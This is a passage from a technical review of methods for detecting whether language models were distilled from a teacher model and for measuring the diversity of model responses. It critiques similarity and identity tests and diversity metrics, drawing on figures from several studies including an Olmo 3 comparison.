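Classifiers can learn such habits without anyone specifying them. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trained one on 10,000 responses from each of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It correctly identified the source of 97.1% of new responses. Shuffling the words reduced this to 88.9%, so much of the signal lies in word choice. But accuracy was still 91.4% after another model paraphrased the responses, so the choice of content matters too.

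Two of their experiments are directly relevant to distillation. In the first, they fine-tuned two base models, one from the Llama family and one from the Gemma family, on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. In the second, they fine-tuned copies of one base model on responses from two different teachers, and a classifier could tell those students apart 98.9% of the time. On this measure, a student's fine-tuning data largely determines how it writes, whichever base model it started from. The first result is also direct evidence that students of the same teacher become more alike.

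Classifiers are less useful for finding an unknown teacher. Sun and colleagues left each model out of the training set in turn, then had the classifier assign that model's responses to one of the others. It assigned 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT. This doesn't establish that Grok learned from ChatGPT, because the classifier had to choose one of five models, and a resemblance doesn't show which model, if either, learned from the other. For example, with ChatGPT left out, the classifier assigned 55.9% of ChatGPT's responses to Microsoft's Phi-4, which Lee and colleagues describe as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT.

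A developer who controls the teacher can also watermark its text by giving the teacher a hidden statistical preference for certain tokens. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports that a teacher's watermark carried over to a student trained on its text. However, the detector also flagged students of the unwatermarked teacher slightly more often than the intended 1% of the time, so even this test needs control students.

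### The Response Similarity Evaluation

Lee and colleagues wanted a score that would measure how far existing models had been distilled, even when nobody outside the company knew how it had trained them. Their Response Similarity Evaluation (RSE) gives the same prompt to a test model and a reference model. A third model, acting as judge, rates the test model's response from 0 to 2 on each of three aspects:

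- style, such as formality, word choice and punctuation
- logical structure, meaning the order of ideas and the reasoning
- content, meaning the facts and examples

The judge then gives an overall score from 1 (very dissimilar) to 5 (very similar).

The prompts came from ArenaHard for general reasoning, Numina for mathematics and ShareGPT for following instructions. Numina and ShareGPT supplied 1,000 prompts each. The reference model was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

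| Test model | RSE, average of three sets | RSE, mathematics only | Overlap in word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.628 | 3.726 | 0.213 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.740 | 4.114 | 0.189 |
| Phi-4 | 4.045 | 4.403 | 0.277 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.102 | 4.130 | 0.220 |
| Qwen-Max | 4.174 | 4.342 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 4.240 | 4.312 | 0.269 |

On average, Qwen-Max was nearly as similar to the reference as an earlier version of GPT-4o. Lee and colleagues took this as a sign that Qwen-Max was heavily distilled, and they took the low scores of Llama and Claude as a sign of little distillation. The judge's ranking differs from the ranking by word pairs, and they saw this as evidence that the judge's scores also reflect the logic of a response.

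Lee and colleagues also scored six models that DeepSeek had openly distilled from R1, using R1 as the reference and only mathematics prompts. The score rose with size among the students built on Qwen, from 3.249 at 1.5 billion parameters to 3.648 at 7 billion, 3.724 at 14 billion and 3.770 at 32 billion. The two Llama students scored 3.243 at 8 billion and 3.783 at 70 billion. Lee and colleagues concluded that larger students learn more of their teacher's patterns. But larger students also solve more problems correctly, and a correct solution is more likely to resemble R1's. Without scores for the same models before distillation, we can't tell which effect explains the trend.

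### Does a high score show distillation?

To validate RSE, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for three epochs on the evaluation data itself, which presumably paired the test prompts with GPT-4o's responses. The model's RSE score rose with every epoch. In mathematics, it was 4.008 after the first epoch, 4.192 after the second and 4.308 after the third.

This shows that the score rises when a model learns the reference responses to the test prompts themselves, but not that RSE can detect distillation from other prompts, which is the situation in practice. Lee and colleagues also gave no score for the model before this training, so we can't tell how much of the 4.008 was there already.

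The absolute values are a bigger problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.114 for similarity to GPT-4o in mathematics, higher than the fine-tuned model scored even after an epoch on the test data. Yet Lee and colleagues consider Claude one of the least distilled models. Phi-4 and Qwen-Max both scored higher than the earlier version of GPT-4o.

The R1 students' scores support the same conclusion. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student scored 3.770 against its own teacher, R1, well below Claude's score against GPT-4o. On style, where imitation should be most visible, the student scored 1.158 out of 2 and Claude scored 1.656. The comparison is inexact because the references differ and R1's long reasoning may be harder to match than GPT-4o's shorter answers. But a raw score cannot establish distillation if a known student can score lower than a model that is probably not a student.

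The R1 students also scored almost as high on RSE against OpenAI's o1-preview as against R1, their teacher. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 3.653 against o1-preview and 3.770 against R1, while the 70-billion-parameter student scored 3.757 and 3.783.

One reason for such high scores is that correct solutions to a mathematics problem share the same answer and often the same steps, so a judge will give them high marks for content and logic. Another is that models learn from overlapping web text, which now includes a lot of other models' output, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge in discussing their second test. A model could therefore sound somewhat like ChatGPT even if its developer never queried ChatGPT.

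### Asking a model who made it

The second test, the Identity Consistency Evaluation, checks for a cruder sign of imitation. A student trained on unfiltered responses may learn to say that it is Claude or that OpenAI built it. Lee and colleagues started from 50 questions about a model's developer, location and technology. An automated tool then varied the prompts to get past the model's usual description of itself, and another model checked the answers against the facts.

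The loose score counts any contradiction, including those made while a model is playing a role. The strict score counts only false claims to be a known model or to come from its developer. The hard score requires the response to mention such a name when the prompt did not. GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the largest number of suspicious answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Doubao gave almost none.

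DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.34 on the loose test, 0.25 on the strict one and 0.07 on the hard one. The drop from 0.25 to 0.07 suggests that many of the false claims followed a prompt that had already mentioned a relevant name.

Developers can also easily change a model's answers about its identity without changing anything else. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B had a strict score of 0.208, and the instruction-tuned version had 0.001. Lee and colleagues interpret such gaps as showing that base models are more distilled. But the tuned version was built from the base version, so it was also trained on everything the base version was. A simpler explanation is that tuning taught it to give its own name. Phi-4 mostly named Microsoft as its developer despite relying heavily on GPT's outputs, and Lee and colleagues suggest that its developers had curated the identity data.

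The test can also give false positives. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) compared the outputs of models that misstated their identity and found that they differed markedly, which suggests that these were separate models. A false claim of identity is a reason to investigate further, but it is a poor measure of how closely one model imitates another.

### Subtracting the similarity that was already there

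The remedy for a misleading raw score is to measure the student's starting model too. If $s(M, T)$ is the similarity between the responses of model $M$ and teacher $T$ to the same prompts, the corrected score is

$$\text{gain} = s(\text{student}, T) - s(\text{starting model}, T)$$

Suppose an evaluator compares two models with the same teacher on a five-point scale.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
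| Starting model's similarity to the teacher | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Finished model's similarity to the teacher | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Gain | 1.2 | 0.1 |

Model B has the higher raw score, but nearly all its similarity to the teacher existed before the training being measured. Model A became much more similar to the teacher during that training.

Some of A's gain may still have nothing to do with the original teacher. A control student of the kind Stanton and colleagues used can help measure that part. Suppose an evaluator trains A's starting model on the same prompts, but with traces from an unrelated teacher, and this control scores 3.3 against the original teacher. Then 0.7 of A's gain comes from learning to answer such prompts well, and the remaining 0.5 is specific to the original teacher. If the two teachers share an origin, the control will also pick up some of the original teacher's habits, and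 0.5 will be an underestimate.

A gain in similarity is easier to interpret when compared with the largest possible gain. The natural ceiling is the similarity between two of the teacher's own responses, which Gudibande and colleagues measured in their ChatGPT imitation experiments. Their LLaMA student's word overlap with ChatGPT rose from 19.5 to 42.5, and the ceiling was 49.2, so the student closed $(42.5 - 19.5)/(49.2 - 19.5)$, or 77%, of the gap.

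On open-ended tasks, a student may overlap with its teacher before distillation almost as much as the teacher overlaps with itself. For *Are all LLMs the same?*, Kayser-Bril (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for lists of 200 dates in world history. Two lists from ChatGPT had 18 events in common out of 100, while a list from ChatGPT and one from Gemini had 14. If Gemini became a perfect copy of ChatGPT, the overlap would rise by only four events, so an evaluator would need many lists to detect the change.

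### How well the correction works

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, tested this kind of correction on 19 students with known teachers. For each student, they scored four candidate teachers and picked the one with the highest score, first using raw scores and then after subtracting the score of an earlier checkpoint of the student. The table gives the percentage of students for which each method picked the right teacher, where guessing would give 25%.

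| Score | Teacher: Llama 3.3 70B | Teacher: Qwen3-8B | Teacher: GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram overlap, raw | 100 | 33 | 0 |
| N-gram overlap, corrected | 88 | 67 | 17 |
| Embedding similarity, raw | 100 | 17 | 0 |
| Embedding similarity, corrected | 50 | 67 | 0 |
| Likelihood of teacher's text, raw | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Likelihood of teacher's text, corrected | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Raw likelihood did badly because some teachers write text that is easy for any model to predict. Subtracting the earlier checkpoint's likelihood removes those teachers' advantage. Correcting the text-based scores improved the results for Qwen but worsened them for Llama, and neither corrected score reliably identified students of GPT-OSS. The correction is sound in principle, but a corrected text score is still a rough measure, so probabilities are preferable when an evaluator has access to them.

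The earlier checkpoint must also come from before the distillation. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied the likelihood method of Rawat and colleagues to 12 public models that other developers had built on R1's students. On mathematics prompts, the method identified R1 as the teacher of all 12 when the baseline was the original Qwen model, but of only three when the baseline was the already distilled student, because subtracting that baseline removed the effect of the distillation.

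The choice of prompts also matters. Even with the right baseline, the same method identified R1 as the teacher of none of the 12 models on one set of conversation prompts and of four on another. Jang and colleagues also asked two language models to judge which candidate had taught each model. Each judge was right about at least 11 of the 12 models on mathematics prompts, but about at most one on conversation prompts. RSE also relies on judges, but they rate similarity rather than name a teacher.

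Jang and colleagues' method needs only current responses, so it is useful when only the company has the starting model. It compares patterns of grammar, as Wadhwa and colleagues did, but uses the other candidate teachers as the baseline. If a student is much closer to R1 than those candidates are, general resemblance between models is unlikely to be the only reason. The method identified R1 for all 12 models on all four prompt sets. It became much less precise when the candidates included close relatives of the teacher, and Jang and colleagues warn that failing to detect a teacher does not show that the developer didn't use one.

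Ten of the 12 models were trained further by reinforcement learning or similar methods, without any new text from R1, and their output still recognisably resembled R1's. A model that has just finished reinforcement learning may therefore have got much of its style from an earlier teacher. Anyone comparing reinforcement learning with distillation needs to know which checkpoint the reinforcement learning started from.

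## How to measure the diversity of a model's responses

Evaluators usually measure response diversity by sampling several responses to each prompt, scoring how much they differ, and averaging the scores over many prompts. They do not need to know anything about the model's teacher to do this.

Diversity measures often disagree because they capture different kinds of variation. As in the arithmetic answers, two responses can share a method but no wording, or share much of their wording but reach different answers.

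### Differences in wording

Distinct-n divides the number of different n-grams in a set of responses, $U$, by the total number of n-grams, $C$:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{U}{C}$$

A model gets a low score if it repeats itself, but also if it writes at length, because common words recur. In *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022) drew texts of different lengths from one fixed distribution of words and found that the score fell sharply as the texts got longer. They note that psychologists had met the same problem when they used this ratio to study children's speech.

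Their corrected version, Expectation-Adjusted Distinct (EAD), replaces the denominator with the number of different tokens that $C$ random draws from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens would produce on average:

$$\text{EAD} = \frac{U}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

Across ten dialogue generation methods, the rank correlation with human ratings of diversity rose from 0.42 to 0.62 for everyday conversations, but only from 0.62 to 0.65 for film subtitles. On text from Twitter, EAD still fell as the text got longer.

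EAD still depends on length for the small sets that evaluators sample from one prompt, although *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as independent of length. Sixteen responses of 200 tokens contain 3,200 tokens. Drawing that many at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce about 3,150 different tokens, so EAD is only 1.6% higher than distinct-1. Real text repeats common words far more than random draws do, so longer responses will still tend to score lower.

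Self-BLEU, which comes from *Texygen* (2018), measures overlap between responses. BLEU is a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's n-grams also appear in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU treats each response $y$ in a set $S$ as the text and all the others as references:

$$\text{self-BLEU}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S}\text{BLEU}(y,\; S \setminus \{y\})$$

A high score means low diversity. The ranking of models can depend on the maximum length of the n-grams. Among six models in *Texygen*, TextGAN ranked third in diversity when the longest n-grams were two words long, but fifth when they were five words long.

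These measures capture only wording. In the Olmo 3 study by Karouzos and colleagues, EAD for creative writing more than tripled between the base model and the final trace-trained model, even though the responses became more similar in meaning.

### Differences in meaning

Mean pairwise embedding distance compares meanings. If $e_i$ is the embedding of response $i$ and there are $K$ responses, it is

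$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so $D$ is 0 when all the responses have the same embedding and near 1 when they are unrelated. An embedding mostly reflects what a text is about, so two solutions to the same problem will have similar embeddings even if one gives the answer 11 and the other 21.

An inference classifier can detect that kind of difference. Given two sentences, it predicts whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. In *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, Stasaski and Hearst (2022) run such a classifier on every pair of responses in both orders. They add 1 to the diversity score for each contradiction, subtract 1 for each entailment and ignore neutral pairs. A second version weights each point by the classifier's confidence.

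Because this total grows with the number of responses, Karouzos and colleagues use an average:

$$D_{\text{NLI}} = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}s_{ij}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction, averaged over both orders of the pair. A score of 0 means that the responses all entail each other, 1 means that entailment and contradiction are equally probable on average, and anything higher means that contradiction is more probable.

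Stasaski and Hearst compared several measures on two sets of short replies to online conversations, which Guy Tevet and Jonathan Berant had built to test such measures. In the first set, a model wrote the replies at different temperatures. In the second, people wrote groups of replies that always varied in wording but had either similar or different meanings. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with the temperature for the first set and with the intended variety of meaning for the second.

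| Measure | Temperature | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Contradiction score, counted | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Contradiction score, weighted by confidence | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Human ratings | 0.81 | 0.63 |

Distinct-n tracks temperature very well but measures diversity of meaning poorly. In the last column, the differences between embeddings and contradiction scores are too small to favour either.

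For human-written replies, the number of entailments alone had a correlation of −0.65 with human ratings of diversity, about as strong as the full score's 0.63. The number of contradictions alone had a correlation of 0.46. So the full score seems to work mainly by detecting replies that repeat each other.

It also has trouble with long responses, because these classifiers learn from single sentences. To handle this, Karouzos and colleagues compared the first sentence of one response with the first of another, the second with the second, and so on. Two responses that make the same points in a different order could therefore be scored as different. A model may also score high because it contradicts itself, for example by answering 11 half the time and 21 the other half.

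### The number of different responses

The Vendi Score estimates how many different responses a set contains, which is easier to interpret than an average distance of, say, 0.3. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) took the idea from ecologists, who measure a habitat's diversity by its "effective number" of species. This number is lower if a few species dominate.

The calculation starts from a table $K$ of the similarities between every two of the $n$ responses, with 1 for identical and 0 for wholly different. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, which always add up to 1, the score is the exponential of their entropy:

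$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right)$$

Take four responses that form two identical pairs, with no similarity across the pairs:

$$\frac{K}{4} = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0. Their entropy is $\log 2$ (a zero eigenvalue contributes nothing), so the Vendi Score is 2.

The next table shows why this is easier to interpret than an average distance. It uses a hypothetical example of sixteen responses divided into equal-sized groups, where responses in the same group are identical and responses in different groups are completely different.

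| Number of groups | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 8 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 16 |

The distance barely changes between eight groups and sixteen, while the Vendi Score doubles.

The Vendi Score depends heavily on the measure of similarity. If the two pairs in the first example had a similarity of 0.5 to each other instead of 0, the score would be 1.75, and at 0.8 it would be 1.38. Embeddings of two answers to the same question are usually somewhat similar, so two quite different solutions might score only 1.4. When an evaluator calculates the Vendi Score and the average distance from the same embeddings, as Karouzos and colleagues did, agreement between the two measures does not independently confirm either result.

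The Vendi Score gives rare responses little weight. A set of fifteen identical responses and one completely different one scores only 1.26. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends it to a family of scores with an adjustable "order". Low orders give rare items more influence, while the infinite order is the most sensitive to duplicates.

### Token entropy

The measures so far need several complete responses to each prompt. Token entropy uses the model's probabilities directly. The evaluator calculates the entropy of the next-token distribution at each position of a response and takes the average:

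$$\bar H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}H(\pi_t)$$

This measure takes little compute, and it captures options that were likely but not sampled. But it gives every choice between tokens equal weight, whether or not it affects the meaning.

Suppose one model writes twenty-token solutions. It chooses between two methods at the first token with equal probability, and every later token is certain. Its average entropy per token is $0.693/20$, or about 0.035 nats. Another model always uses the same method but chooses between two equally likely synonyms at each of the twenty positions. Its average entropy per token is 0.693 nats, twenty times higher, and it can produce about a million wordings of one solution.

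A fall in token entropy after training does not establish that a model produces fewer distinct ideas. Earlier work had found that token entropy falls, but preliminary experiments in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) found that the differences that matter to users did not necessarily collapse during training.

### Pass@k

When a program can check the answers, researchers often use pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a question is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$. The score for a test is the average over its questions.

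Here are two models on a test of two questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on question 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Success rate on question 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Accuracy | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Pass@16 on question 1 | above 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Pass@16 on question 2 | 0 | 0.972 |
| Pass@16 on the test | 0.50 | 0.98 |

Model A is far more accurate but never solves the second question. Model B is unreliable on both questions but will almost certainly solve each within sixteen attempts. Its pass@k first exceeds Model A's at three attempts (0.57 against 0.50). Pass@k with a large $k$ therefore measures coverage, or how many questions a model can solve at all.

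In practice, nobody knows $p$, and putting the observed success rate into the formula gives a biased estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead generate $n$ attempts per question, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

This estimate is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain at least one correct attempt. With 2 correct attempts out of 20 and $k = 10$, it is 0.76, while the simpler formula gives 0.65. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the method assumes independent attempts and an $n$ reasonably large relative to $k$. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts for values of $k$ up to 100.

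A model can get a perfect pass@k score by solving every question in the same way, so a high score doesn't show variety of method. Guessing can also inflate the score. On multiple-choice questions with four options, sixteen random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time.

The usefulness of a high pass@k also depends on whether users can pick out the correct attempt. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a version of OpenAI's Codex model solved 37.7% of programming problems with one attempt and 77.5% with a hundred, when they used the test suite to choose the program. When they instead chose the one of the hundred programs with the highest average token log-probability, it solved 44.5%. Users who can't check answers would get much less from the extra coverage than pass@k suggests.

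### Diversity over all samples and over correct samples

A model that learns to avoid mistakes will give less diverse responses, even if it keeps every sound method it knew, because there are usually more wrong ways to answer a question than right ones.

Suppose a model answers a question sixteen times, and we count two responses as identical if they use the same method or make the same mistake, and as wholly different otherwise.

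| | Method 1 | Method 2 | Wrong, each in its own way | Vendi Score, all responses | Vendi Score, correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| After training that removes errors only | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| After training that also removes a method | 16 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both kinds of training appear to reduce diversity severely when it is measured over all responses. Measuring it over only the correct responses shows that just the second kind removed a method.

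For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues report diversity with and without the incorrect samples. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems by Chen and colleagues, the base model's mean embedding distance was 0.411 over all samples and 0.123 over correct ones. Most of the measured variety in its programs therefore came from incorrect ones.

A comparison of the diversity of two models' correct responses is fairer if it uses only questions that both models solved at least twice, with the same number of correct responses from each. Measuring diversity requires at least two correct responses to a question, and a weak model may produce these mainly on easy questions, which may have fewer solution methods. A weak model will also have fewer correct responses, which limits its Vendi Score because the score cannot exceed the number of responses.

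### Which variety a task calls for

Poems and gift suggestions can't be filtered for correctness, and on some questions any variety in the answer is a fault. Jain and colleagues, who call low response diversity "intra-model homogenization", distinguish eight categories of task and argue that evaluators should decide what counts as a meaningful difference separately for each.

| Kind of task | Example | Variety wanted |
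|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | None |
| Many correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | Different correct answers |
| Random choice | The roll of an imaginary die | Different outcomes |
| Problem with one solution | The number of divisors of 196 | Different methods, same answer |
| Open-ended problem | A comfortable room that uses little energy | Different solutions |
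| Encyclopaedic question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | Different factual perspectives |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Different plots, genres, settings and so on |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | Different views |

To test whether this matches how people see responses, they asked 22 people to label 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses as the same or meaningfully different. Half the participants saw the definition for the relevant category and half did not, and the two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90. When language models judged the pairs using the category's definition, their verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with those of the people who had not seen it. The correlation was 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.63 for differences in vocabulary. On questions with one correct answer, the correlations for these two general measures were only 0.43 and 0.25.

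The study supports using separate definitions, but it is small, with 15 pairs per category. It also left out problems with one solution, because the participants were not proficient in mathematics. Most research on distilled reasoning models uses such problems, so whether the judges can recognise a different method remains largely untested.

Jain and colleagues also varied the prompt. For mathematics problems, asking for a "different" answer didn't produce different methods, but asking explicitly for different strategies produced two or three strategies across five responses. Repeated sampling from an ordinary prompt therefore shows which methods a model uses by default and may miss others it can use.

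The choice of measures also changed how much quality appeared to drop when GPT-4o was prompted for more variety. The drop looked large when diversity was measured by vocabulary and quality by a general reward model, but it was negligible with measures suited to each task.

### Settings that change the score

Temperature affects almost every measure, and the best setting may differ from one score to another. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that pass@1 was highest at a temperature of 0.2 and pass@100 at 0.8, since more varied attempts help when only one of the 100 has to succeed.

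A comparison can use the same temperature for every model or each model's recommended one. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 throughout, although the recommended temperature for the Olmo 3 base model is 1.0. They found that the base model's embedding distance was 11% lower at 0.6 than at 1.0, and its EAD was 18% lower. On one set of programming problems, the embedding distance was about a third lower.

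The check also changed top-p, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$. Top-p was 0.7 at the recommended setting and 0.95 at the shared one. Raising top-p increases variety, so the drop in temperature alone may have had a larger effect than the one measured. The safest approach is to test each model at several temperatures and compare diversity at similar levels of quality.

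The number of samples matters most for measures that count distinct responses. Sixteen samples cannot give a Vendi Score above 16, even if the model has a hundred equally likely answers. Self-BLEU tends to rise with more samples, because each response has more references to overlap with. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) therefore averages self-BLEU over 100 random subsets of a fixed size. Mean pairwise distance does not rise or fall systematically with the number of samples, though it is noisier with few samples.

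Response length can distort measures of meaning as well as wording. Software often cuts a long response to fit the embedding model's input limit, so the score reflects only the opening. Karouzos and colleagues found that length did not predict diversity across their tasks. Responses averaged 137 words on one task and 142 on another, but the mean distances were 0.128 and 0.262. Length may still matter when two models answer the same prompts, which is the comparison evaluators usually want.

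For reasoning models, an evaluator also has to choose between scoring the whole trace and scoring only the final answer. Two traces may solve a problem by different methods and end with the same short summary. Scoring the whole trace detects this difference, which is lost when only final answers are scored, but it also counts abandoned attempts and mannerisms such as "wait".

Karouzos and colleagues removed the trace-trained models' marked-off reasoning before scoring, so their results concern the variety of final answers, not the variety of reasoning. They left in any working that models without marked-off reasoning wrote in the response itself, which could make those models look more varied by comparison. But on grade-school mathematics, the trace-trained model scored just as low when it had to answer without separate reasoning, so this difference is unlikely to explain its low score there.

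## Diversity after distillation and after reinforcement learning

The Olmo 3 study by Karouzos and colleagues (April 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison, because all 13 of its models share the same 7-billion-parameter base model. They drew 16 responses per prompt on each of 15 tasks, usually with 500 prompts per task, and scored the final answers.

The study includes three groups of models besides the base model. The trace-trained models, which Olmo's developers call Think, were first fine-tuned on reasoning traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and finally RLVR. The broad-data models, called Instruct, went through the same stages, but their fine-tuning responses came from more sources, including GPT models, and had no reasoning traces. Six RL-only models skipped fine-tuning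 and DPO. Four trained on mathematics, code, instruction following or general prompts, and the other two were longer runs on mathematics and code.

The table shows how much semantic diversity (mean embedding distance) each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's.

| | Trace-trained | Broad-data | RL-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 | none |
| DPO | −4 | −23 | none |
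| RL | +4 | −5 | −7 |
| Kept at the end | 38 | 34 | 93 |

Broader data may explain why the broad-data model lost less diversity than the trace-trained model (38% against 62%), but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Fine-tuning for the broad-data models started from the fine-tuned trace-trained checkpoint, so the 38% is the loss that remained after a second round of training had restored some diversity. The two sets of responses also differed in format and content, not just in number of sources. Karouzos and colleagues describe the trace-trained model's larger loss as uniform across all 15 tasks, but their task-by-task figures show the broad-data model losing more on two of them, WildBench (61% against 52%) and IFEval (51% against 45%). DPO then reduced diversity in the broad-data line so much that it finished slightly less diverse than the trace-trained line. In this model family,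 the fine-tuning data affected when diversity was lost more than how much was left at the end.

### More words, fewer meanings

On creative writing, the trace-trained model used a wider vocabulary than the base model but wrote stories that had more in common. Lexical diversity (EAD) rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the effective number of different stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 to 2.6.

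Some of the rise in lexical diversity probably reflects how poorly base models write at length. A base model often repeats itself within a response, which lowers its EAD even when its responses differ greatly from each other. But EAD fell on five tasks, including grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), where it went from 0.45 to 0.32.

The loss of diversity in meaning also depends on the measure. On the same stories, the score based on entailment and contradiction fell only from 1.16 to 1.12, though a model can also score high by contradicting itself. By embedding distance, the trace-trained model kept only 22% of the base model's diversity on PRISM, a set of prompts about values and controversial subjects. This is among the most worrying losses in the study, because losing variety on these prompts is not a matter of removing errors.

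### Suppressing the reasoning

A model that reasons before it answers might settle on one answer while reasoning. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave the trace-trained models an empty reasoning section, so they had to answer immediately. They report that this did not restore diversity on any task, but their figures for the final model are less consistent across tasks.

| Task | Diversity with reasoning | Diversity without | Quality with reasoning | Quality without |
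|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.051 | 0.052 | 93% | 75% |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.117 | 0.060 | 88% | 56% |
| Creative writing | 0.199 | 0.245 | 97% | 93% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% | 13% |
| Summaries of news (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% | 50% |

Quality means accuracy on the first two tasks, the win rate against the base model on creative writing, and the win rate against reference summaries on the last two.

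On Reddit posts, diversity doubled and came close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also became much worse, so much of the added diversity may come from variation among bad summaries. For mathematics and code, the conclusion that training had already narrowed the answers is well supported. Creative writing is the one case where users might accept lower quality for more diversity, though the gain is small.

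### Correct answers only

The next table leaves out errors and gives the mean embedding distance among correct answers only.

| Task | Base | Trace-trained | Broad-data | RL-only (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.135 | 0.050 | 0.074 | 0.110–0.137 |
| MATH, algebra | 0.119 | 0.059 | 0.057 | 0.104–0.120 |
| MATH, geometry | 0.145 | 0.091 | 0.087 | 0.127–0.135 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 0.333 | 0.187 | 0.155 | 0.271–0.371 |

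Both fine-tuned lines lost variety among good answers on every row. Karouzos and colleagues estimate that this accounts for 83% of the total loss of variety on IFEval, 57–64% in mathematics and less than 10% on HumanEval. Their table implies a share of 70% for the trace-trained model on GSM8K, above their range for mathematics, since distance fell by 0.121 over all answers and by 0.085 over correct ones.

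Repeated sampling helps less when a model's correct answers vary little. Taking the most common of 16 answers on GSM8K raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and the trace-trained model's by 0.4. Much of that difference arises because the trace-trained model had little room to improve: its accuracy was already 93%, and no model solved more than 97% of the questions within 16 attempts. The effect is clearer on HumanEval, where the trace-trained model beat the broad-data model with one attempt (87.7% against 81.2%) but fell behind it with 16 (95.7% against 98.2%).

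### Did the RL-only models keep their diversity by learning little?

The RL-only models scored between 49.8% and 61.0% on GSM8K, compared with 56.0% for the base model and 93% for the trace-trained model. In algebra, the RL-only models scored 48–54%, compared with 50% for the base model. Because RL improved accuracy so little here, the 93% in the first table is a poor guide to how much diversity is lost when RL does improve accuracy.

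In one algebra comparison by Karouzos and colleagues, the RL-only and trace-trained mathematics models were both about 49% accurate, and the RL-only model's correct answers were twice as diverse. But the researchers had lowered the trace-trained model's accuracy to that level by suppressing its reasoning, and the RL-only model was no better than the base model. The comparison therefore does not show how much diversity a successful RL run would have kept.

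A few RL-only models did improve a great deal on particular tasks, and these cases are more informative.

| Task and measure | Base | RL-only model that improved | Trace-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, accuracy | 18% | 67% (longer code run) | 91% |
| HumanEval, diversity of correct programs | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.126 |
| Alpaca (general requests), win rate against base | – | 77% (general run) | 84% |
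| Alpaca, diversity | 0.319 | 0.155 | 0.146 |
| IFEval, accuracy | 45% | 60% (instruction run) | 79% |
| IFEval, diversity | 0.349 | 0.397 | 0.196 |

On HumanEval, correct programs from the longer code run were about as similar to each other as those from the trace-trained model, as measured with an embedding model made for code. On a measure of program structure, the RL-only model lost less diversity than the trace-trained model (they scored 0.576 and 0.531, against 0.590 for the base model). On Alpaca, the general run lost about half the base model's diversity, ending close to the trace-trained model's level.

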